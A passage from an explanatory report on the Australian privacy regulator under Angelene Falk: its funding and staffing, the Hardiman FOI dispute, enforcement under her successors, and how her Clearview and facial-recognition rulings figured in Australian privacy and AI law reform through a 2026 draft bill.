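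This history makes the "right tool" defence stronger than it was at the hearing. Falk had very few options between an order that carried no fine and an expensive Federal Court case. But this gap explains her handling of moderate breaches better than her handling of the worst ones, for which she could already go to court. She did so against Facebook in 2020, then not again for three and a half years.

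### Money and staff

Anna Johnston, a privacy consultant, has argued that low funding and the rarity of penalties left the office without authority. The funding figures support part of her argument. The table draws on the OAIC's briefing papers, its statements to senators and IDM's *Funding Squeeze hits OAIC as Privacy Reforms Land*. Freedom of information (FOI) reviews, the other large part of Falk's job, are appeals against agencies' decisions on requests for documents.

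| Financial year | Funding (A$ million) | Staff cap | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | – | 93 | 928 new FOI reviews; 851 open at year end |
| 2019–20 | – | 124 | 1,067 new FOI reviews; 1,089 open at year end |
| 2022–23 | 29.7 | 167 | 1,647 new FOI reviews; 2,004 open at year end |
| 2023–24 | 46.5 | 192 | 2,422 privacy complaints open in February |
| 2025–26 | 39.8 | 176 | 3,948 new privacy complaints in nine months |
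| 2026–27 | 36.6 | 175 | Over 100,000 more small businesses to oversee |

Governments more than doubled the office's staff cap during Falk's term, but they gave it much of its privacy money for short periods. The 2019–20 budget provided A$25.1 million over three years for privacy complaints and for enforcement against social media and other online services. The 2023–24 budget promised A$45.2 million for privacy, including A$17.8 million for the first year, according to Mondaq's *Federal Budget 2023/24 increased privacy funding for the OAIC*. Even after that increase, the briefing papers forecast that total funding would fall by 48 per cent, and staffing by 66 positions, within two years.

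A penalty case can easily outlast such grants, as the Facebook case did by running for almost five years. A regulator who expects to lose a third of her budget next July has good reason to hesitate before starting another. Falk had to plan without knowing that the government would renew enough of the money to keep 2025–26 funding about A$15 million above the forecast.

Funding was not the only constraint, because the OAIC also struggled to hire and keep staff. In 2022–23, the year of the Optus and Medibank breaches, the major investigations branch was budgeted for 5.6 staff but averaged 2.9. It spent only A$529,950, though this leaves out some of the cost of investigations, because the legal branch, which spent A$7.4 million, paid the outside lawyers. The OAIC had lost 35 per cent of its permanent staff the year before, about twice the rate for small agencies, and blamed a tight labour market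 for its trouble in hiring. Turnover fell to 15 per cent in 2022–23, and by June 2023 the investigations branch had 8.6 staff.

The same papers contain some evidence about management. After a staff survey in 2023, the research firm Ipsos told the OAIC's leaders that the office would work better with fewer competing priorities, fewer layers of decision-making and more tolerance for risk. Only 38 per cent of employees thought their team had the tools and resources to do its job well. Low tolerance for risk could plausibly lead a regulator to sue rarely, though the survey was not about litigation.

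Complaints from the public rose by 34 per cent in 2022–23, and the share of open complaints more than a year old rose from 14 per cent in June 2023 to about 17 per cent in February 2024. Delays were getting worse, but "endless" was an exaggeration, because most open complaints were less than a year old.

### The Hardiman dispute

FOI reviews were slower, and the delays led to a public quarrel about how Falk ran the office. Leo Hardiman became FOI commissioner in April 2022 and resigned with effect from May 2023. He said on leaving that he lacked the power to make the changes needed to speed up reviews. At the Senate inquiry that followed, he blamed Falk's management as well as the shortage of money.

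Falk rejected this. In notes the OAIC prepared for the inquiry, she said that she had increased the staff assigned to FOI from about 18 in 2018–19 to about 22 in 2022–23, and that a disputed recruitment freeze in 2021 had lasted three weeks. According to the notes, she also asked the government for help in submissions in November 2018 and September 2019, and told senators in October 2019 that she needed at least nine more FOI staff, at about A$1.65 million a year. The government gave her nothing extra for FOI until the 2021–22 budget, which paid for a commissioner and three staff. In 2022 the OAIC calculated that it needed another 16.6 positions, but the next year's budget again had no new money for FOI.

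The results are consistent with both accounts. The office completed 659 reviews in 2018–19 and 1,519 in 2022–23, a much larger increase than the growth in staff. Over the same period, the average age of an open review rose from 9.1 months to 18.9. Falk found another A$650,000 for FOI in 2022–23, but the office spent only A$66,000 of it that year. The office might also have struggled to spend a bigger grant.

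The OAIC spent some of its privacy funding on FOI, but not much. According to the notes, this subsidy was A$107,000 in 2018–19 and peaked at A$809,000 in 2021–22, for a total of about A$2.3 million over five years. That might have paid for a few contested court cases, but it could not have funded frequent litigation.

The more serious problem was probably that Falk's attention was divided, since until Hardiman's appointment she carried much of the responsibility for FOI on top of her privacy work. John Pane, a board member of Electronic Frontiers Australia, blamed budget cuts and the merging of the commissioners' jobs for "deep structural" flaws dating from 2015. Governments had merged the jobs, but Falk defended the arrangement. She told senators in February 2019 that one person could do all three jobs effectively and that the shortage was of case officers.

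The inquiry did not quickly settle the argument. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Additional Documents* include a further statement from Hardiman in September 2023, a correction of the OAIC's own evidence in October and a letter from Falk in November. Meanwhile, the government had funded an outside review of the whole agency, which Falk welcomed. A review planned in 2018 had not gone ahead. Ministers wanted the review to give the OAIC a structure with "a greater enforcement focus", according to Mondaq's *Renewed focus on enforcing the Privacy Act 1988 (Cth)*, so they too thought the budget was not the only problem.

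### Enforcement after Falk

The OAIC reorganised itself in December 2024. Its *Annual report 2024–25* (2025) describes a "risk-based, education and enforcement-focused posture". According to ACC, an association of company lawyers, the office began its first privacy compliance sweep in January 2026, checking the privacy policies of businesses in six sectors that collect information in person, such as pharmacies and rental agencies. On 3 December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices. Crotty (2026), in *Privacy crackdown puts handling of tenant data under scrutiny*, treats them as a warning to the rental sector.

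More funding cannot explain the change, because the OAIC's funding for 2026–27 is 8 per cent lower than the year before and more than a fifth lower than in Falk's last full year, before adjusting for inflation. Kind said in 2024 that if she could have anything, it would be "an unlimited enforcement budget". *Australian privacy watchdog sees growing workload, shrinking budget* (Maguire, 2026) reports warnings from privacy experts that underfunding could undermine enforcement.

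Kind could issue the notices because Parliament had by then given the OAIC a version of the powers Falk had requested. They let her penalise a poor privacy policy without spending two years in court. A change of priorities explains much of the rest. In iTnews' *Privacy watchdog to refocus on "systemic harms and market practices"*, Kind explained that some complaints might not deserve an investigation even if they revealed a breach. This is close to the freedom Falk had wanted, but it disadvantages individuals. As of February 2026, someone with a new complaint could expect to wait six to 12 months before the office made much progress on it.

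The OAIC's own figures look better. The OAIC (2026) told senators in February that it had closed 34 per cent more privacy complaints than in the same period a year earlier. These took an average of 5.9 months, the shortest time in four years. However, new cases had risen by 72 per cent, and the average excludes complaints that are still open. The FOI figures are firmer evidence that the way the office was organised mattered. In 2024–25 the office completed 41 per cent more reviews while applications rose by 21 per cent, with less money than Falk had in 2023–24.

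Kind and Tydd also inherited lawsuits that the OAIC had filed under Falk and that were ready to produce results. These led to the Meta settlement, which is the annual report's most prominent enforcement success, and then to the first court-ordered penalties in October 2025.

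## How did the record figure in the debate over Australian AI law?

People on several sides of the debate over AI law cited Falk's rulings. Kind cited the Clearview ruling when she warned companies about collecting data to train AI models, and Edward Santow cited it in calling for new legislation. A child-protection campaigner blamed the OAIC's decisions for holding back the police. It is much harder to show that the rulings changed any statute.

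### The Privacy Act Review

In February 2023, after reviewing the Privacy Act for more than two years, the Attorney-General's Department published 116 proposals for changing it. That September, the government agreed with 38 proposals, agreed in principle with 68 and noted the other ten, according to Mondaq's *Australian Government endorses sweeping reforms to Australian privacy laws*.

Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Federal Government gives broad support for significantly changed Privacy Act* reports that the government accepted in principle a proposal to make organisations carry out a privacy impact assessment before high-risk activities such as facial recognition. Another proposal, quoted in Bright Law's *Privacy Act Review Report Government response*, was to "consider how" stricter risk assessment rules for biometric information might work, and did not commit anyone to adopting them.

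The Australian Government's *Government Response Privacy Act Review Report* (2023) drew on work from Falk's office, citing the OAIC's 2023 survey of public attitudes. In that survey, 89 per cent of respondents wanted more privacy legislation and only 32 per cent felt in control of their data. The survey helped the government argue for reform, but it is not evidence that Falk's determinations persuaded anyone.

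Falk's submissions are a more likely source of influence. She had asked this review for the power to issue infringement notices, and the government agreed to grant it. But many others also gave their views on the Act, with about 900 written submissions across the whole reform process.

On facial recognition, the documented influence is that of the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute, where Santow worked, rather than Falk's. The university's statement *Welcoming reform following the Privacy Act Review* reports that the review "refers positively" to the institute's model law. The review's report came 15 months after Falk published the Clearview determination, but the timing alone proves little, and CHOICE's exposé of facial recognition in shops had appeared in between.

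### What Parliament passed in 2024

The government introduced its first package of amendments on 12 September 2024, a month after Falk left, and Parliament passed it on 29 November, according to the *Australia federal privacy reform infographic*. The package dealt with 23 of the 116 proposals, as Allens' *A new era for privacy* (2026) notes.

The regulator's main gain was a range of penalties below the A$50 million maximum. A court can now fine a company up to A$3.3 million for an interference with privacy that is not serious, and up to A$330,000 for certain administrative breaches. The OAIC can also respond to those administrative breaches itself by issuing an infringement notice, or a compliance notice telling the organisation what to fix. The commissioner can hold public inquiries if the minister directs or approves them. These powers began on 11 December 2024.

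The amendments also created a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, which took effect on 10 June 2025. The OAIC has no direct role in those cases, though the Information Commissioner can appear in one with the court's permission.

The rule most relevant to AI starts on 10 December 2026. It applies to organisations that use a computer program to make, or contribute substantially to, decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. Their privacy policies will have to state what kinds of decisions are involved and what kinds of personal information the program uses.

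This duty is modest because it does not require the organisation to explain any particular decision to the person affected. The government had fully accepted a right to ask for such an explanation, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth, but left it out of the 2024 Act. A privacy policy is also a weak way of informing people, as the 7-Eleven case showed.

### Applying existing law to generative AI

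The OAIC's position is that AI companies already have to obey the Privacy Act. Kind's August 2024 statement on Clearview most clearly connects Falk's rulings to AI policy. Kind announced that she would take no further action against Clearview, but said that practices like its were "increasingly common" because of the drive to develop generative AI. She promised guidance for companies that train generative AI models and for those that use them.

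AI developers start much as Clearview did, with a program that crawls the web and copies pages, including pages about people. Falk's reasoning implies that this copying counts as collecting personal information even if anyone can view the pages, and that a person who posts something online has not agreed to an unknown company's commercial use of it. If the copied material is sensitive, such as a post about the writer's illness, the company generally needs consent under APP 3.3. A foreign developer whose crawler copies from Australian servers might have an Australian link under the tribunal's reasoning.

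The tribunal treated Clearview's photographs as sensitive information because the company used them for biometric identification. A company that trains an image generator on the same photographs is not trying to identify anyone, so the rule requiring consent to collect sensitive information may not cover every face in its data. For ordinary personal information, a case would probably depend on whether the company collected it fairly, an issue on which the tribunal disagreed with Falk.

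Her reasoning about consent also relied on the platforms' bans on scraping. That reasoning is more useful against an outsider who copies posts than against a platform whose terms let it train a model on its own users' posts.

In August 2023, the OAIC under Falk and 11 other privacy regulators issued a joint statement on data scraping, addressed mainly to social media companies and other sites that host personal information. The regulators told them to take reasonable steps against unlawful scraping. A site might, for example, limit how many profiles an account can visit in an hour or look for patterns that suggest a bot. The statement created no new law, but large platforms often have staff and revenue in Australia, so the OAIC has a better chance of making them act than it had with Clearview.

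The OAIC published its two AI guides in October 2024. It warned developers not to assume they may train a model on data just because it is public, and advised organisations not to enter personal information into public chatbots. The guides explain how the OAIC reads the Act, but a court or tribunal could read it differently.

Private lawyers have given similar advice about facial recognition. In *The Australian Government's response to the Privacy Act review*, Azzopardi and Greenslade (2024) pointed out that the Act already treats biometric templates as sensitive information, and they expected the reforms to strengthen the rules.

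### Santow's model law and high-risk AI

Santow accepted that the Privacy Act could apply to Clearview but thought a general privacy law was not enough. As Human Rights Commissioner, he had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in sensitive decisions until legislation controlled it. He later pressed the federal government to act urgently, according to Biometric Update's *No let up as Aussies push for federal laws governing facial recognition*. Adelaide's city council had meanwhile refused to let the South Australian police use the technology until a law was in place.

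An op-ed from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, also drew on Falk's record in arguing that the law needed to be clearer. It described the Clearview determination as the OAIC's most extensive treatment of facial recognition so far.

Santow and his colleagues Nicholas Davis and Lauren Perry published their model law in September 2022. Anyone developing or deploying a facial recognition system would first have to assess its effect on human rights and rate its risk as base-level, elevated or high. The rating would depend on where the system operates, what it does, how accurate it is, whether its output is used in important decisions, and whether people can freely refuse. The organisation would publish the assessment and register it with the regulator, who could challenge the rating. Higher ratings would bring stricter duties. The law would prohibit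 high-risk uses except in defined circumstances, including some police work under extra safeguards.

Falk's cases lend this scheme some support. Neither 7-Eleven nor the federal police had assessed the risks before using facial recognition, and a duty to file an assessment would have required both to consider them first. The scheme would also have put obligations on the Australian users of Clearview's tool, whom a regulator can reach, though Clearview itself could have ignored a facial recognition law about as easily as the Privacy Act.

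The government considered a similar approach for AI in general. Its Department of Industry opened a consultation on "safe and responsible AI" in June 2023, and in January 2024 the government said that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm from high-risk systems. In September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including risk management, testing and human oversight. Two months later, a Senate committee on adopting AI recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses. This work overlapped with the end of Falk's term and addressed some of the same concerns, but that does not show that her rulings prompted it.

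### Money and penalties

Anna Johnston's complaint about low funding and rare penalties supports better funding and enforcement of existing law rather than a new statute. If the law already covered Clearview, 7-Eleven and the police, a new statute would mostly give an overstretched office more to do. The OAIC's workload makes this plausible. Its *Privacy Folder*, a set of briefing papers from November 2025, lists nine privacy determinations so far that year. Three dismissed the complaint, and only one, against Kmart, concerned facial recognition. The office was also preparing for about 120,000 businesses newly covered by money-laundering rules, with no extra funding to regulate them.

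The OAIC also said it issued so few determinations because it uses them chiefly for education and deterrence, where a decision is likely to influence a whole sector. The Clearview ruling fits this description well, but it also shows the weakness of relying on deterrence, since other companies could see that Clearview had paid nothing.

However, Falk had asked for both funding and new powers, so her account of the problem does not support treating funding and legislation as alternatives.

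### Objections to more regulation

Castro warned in 2021 that Falk's reading of the Act would drive away companies with new technology. The OAIC reported that by November 2025 Bunnings was calling for law reform to let shops use facial recognition widely. That use would go well beyond the limited purpose the tribunal accepted a few months later.

Colm Gannon, who runs the Australian arm of the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, made the objection with the highest stakes. He told a Senate inquiry in November 2025 that "certain decisions" by the OAIC had made it harder for police to identify the victims and perpetrators of child sexual abuse. The officers who tried Clearview's tool sometimes hoped to identify victims, so the harm he described may be real. But Falk did not forbid the police to use facial recognition, and Clearview had blocked Australian users 19 months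 before she ruled against it, though only after the OAIC had begun asking questions.

The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, objected to the cost of regulation in general. In an interim report in August 2025, it urged the government to pause the mandatory guardrails until it had checked existing laws for gaps. It also proposed letting organisations choose to comply with the Privacy Act by meeting a "best interests" test instead of following the usual rules on matters such as notice and consent. The Commission opposed a right to have personal information erased.

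Kind replied in an opinion piece that the alternative would be "unworkable" if it let organisations withhold basic protections that people already had. She agreed that the Act needed updating and expected the next reforms to focus more on outcomes. In the Bunnings case, the tribunal later accepted the chain's reason for scanning faces but found that it had not properly told its customers. Under a best-interests test, such a retailer might argue that it didn't need to give notice because catching violent offenders served its customers well enough.

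### Policy and the draft bill in late 2026

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the proposed mandatory guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws and the regulators that enforce them, supported by a new AI Safety Institute. This makes the Privacy Act, and the OAIC's capacity to enforce it, more important for AI than they would be under a separate AI statute. Yet according to Pinsent Masons' *Australia’s next set of Privacy Act reforms will address innovation and protection*, the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, had described the Act as "not fit for the digital age", partly with generative AI in mind.

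Rowland released a second package of privacy reforms on 31 August 2026. *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (Rowland, 2026) presented it as a response to AI and wearable devices, among other things. The central change would replace the present rules on collecting, using and disclosing personal information with a single test of whether the handling is "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". *Australia is eyeing a world‑first ‘fair and reasonable’ test for data collection* (IDM, 2026) suggests this could close many of the loopholes companies use. Organisations would have to consider what people reasonably expect, whether they have a genuine choice, whether less data would do, and whether the benefits justify the harm.

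The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Privacy Reform* (2026) does not mention Falk, Clearview or 7-Eleven, but some of the changes it describes would settle arguments about her rulings. A note in the Act would explain that a person can be identifiable without being named if the information allows somebody to single them out. Falk relied on this idea against 7-Eleven, and Richardson and colleagues doubted that a court would accept it. The bill would also make clear that an organisation collects information when it records something an AI system has inferred about a person.

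Another change would remove much of the legal basis for the decision against Clearview. Organisations would no longer need consent to collect sensitive information from a "publicly available document", a term broad enough to include photographs and social media posts. Clearview could argue that its whole database came from such documents. The OAIC might answer that the company makes biometric templates from photographs rather than finding them on the web. The paper leaves this unclear, because it also states that companies using smart glasses need consent to collect templates.

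Clearview would still have to show that its collection was fair and reasonable. The reform could therefore weaken the consent finding that the tribunal upheld, and strengthen Falk's objection, which the tribunal rejected, that the collection was unfair. A Canadian case suggests that such a test can work. The OAIC reports that in May 2025 an Alberta court found the province's exceptions for publicly available data unconstitutional, but upheld the order against Clearview because mass biometric surveillance was not a reasonable purpose.

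The government is also developing measures to help the regulator. One would clarify how the commissioner can enforce a determination in court. Another would let her require anyone who can help an investigation to do so, for instance by giving access to a computer system, and refusal would carry civil penalties. This power might have helped the OAIC find out whether Clearview was still scraping Australian servers, though a company with no assets in the country could ignore that requirement too.

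The package does not include the optional "best interests" pathway the Productivity Commission wanted. It includes a right to erasure, but only against digital platforms with at least A$500 million in annual revenue or an average of 2.5 million monthly users in Australia, so the right would probably not apply to Clearview.

Submissions closed on 18 September 2026, and the Attorney-General's Department said the bill was subject to further government consideration. The consent rule that Falk applied to Clearview remains in force until Parliament passes the bill.
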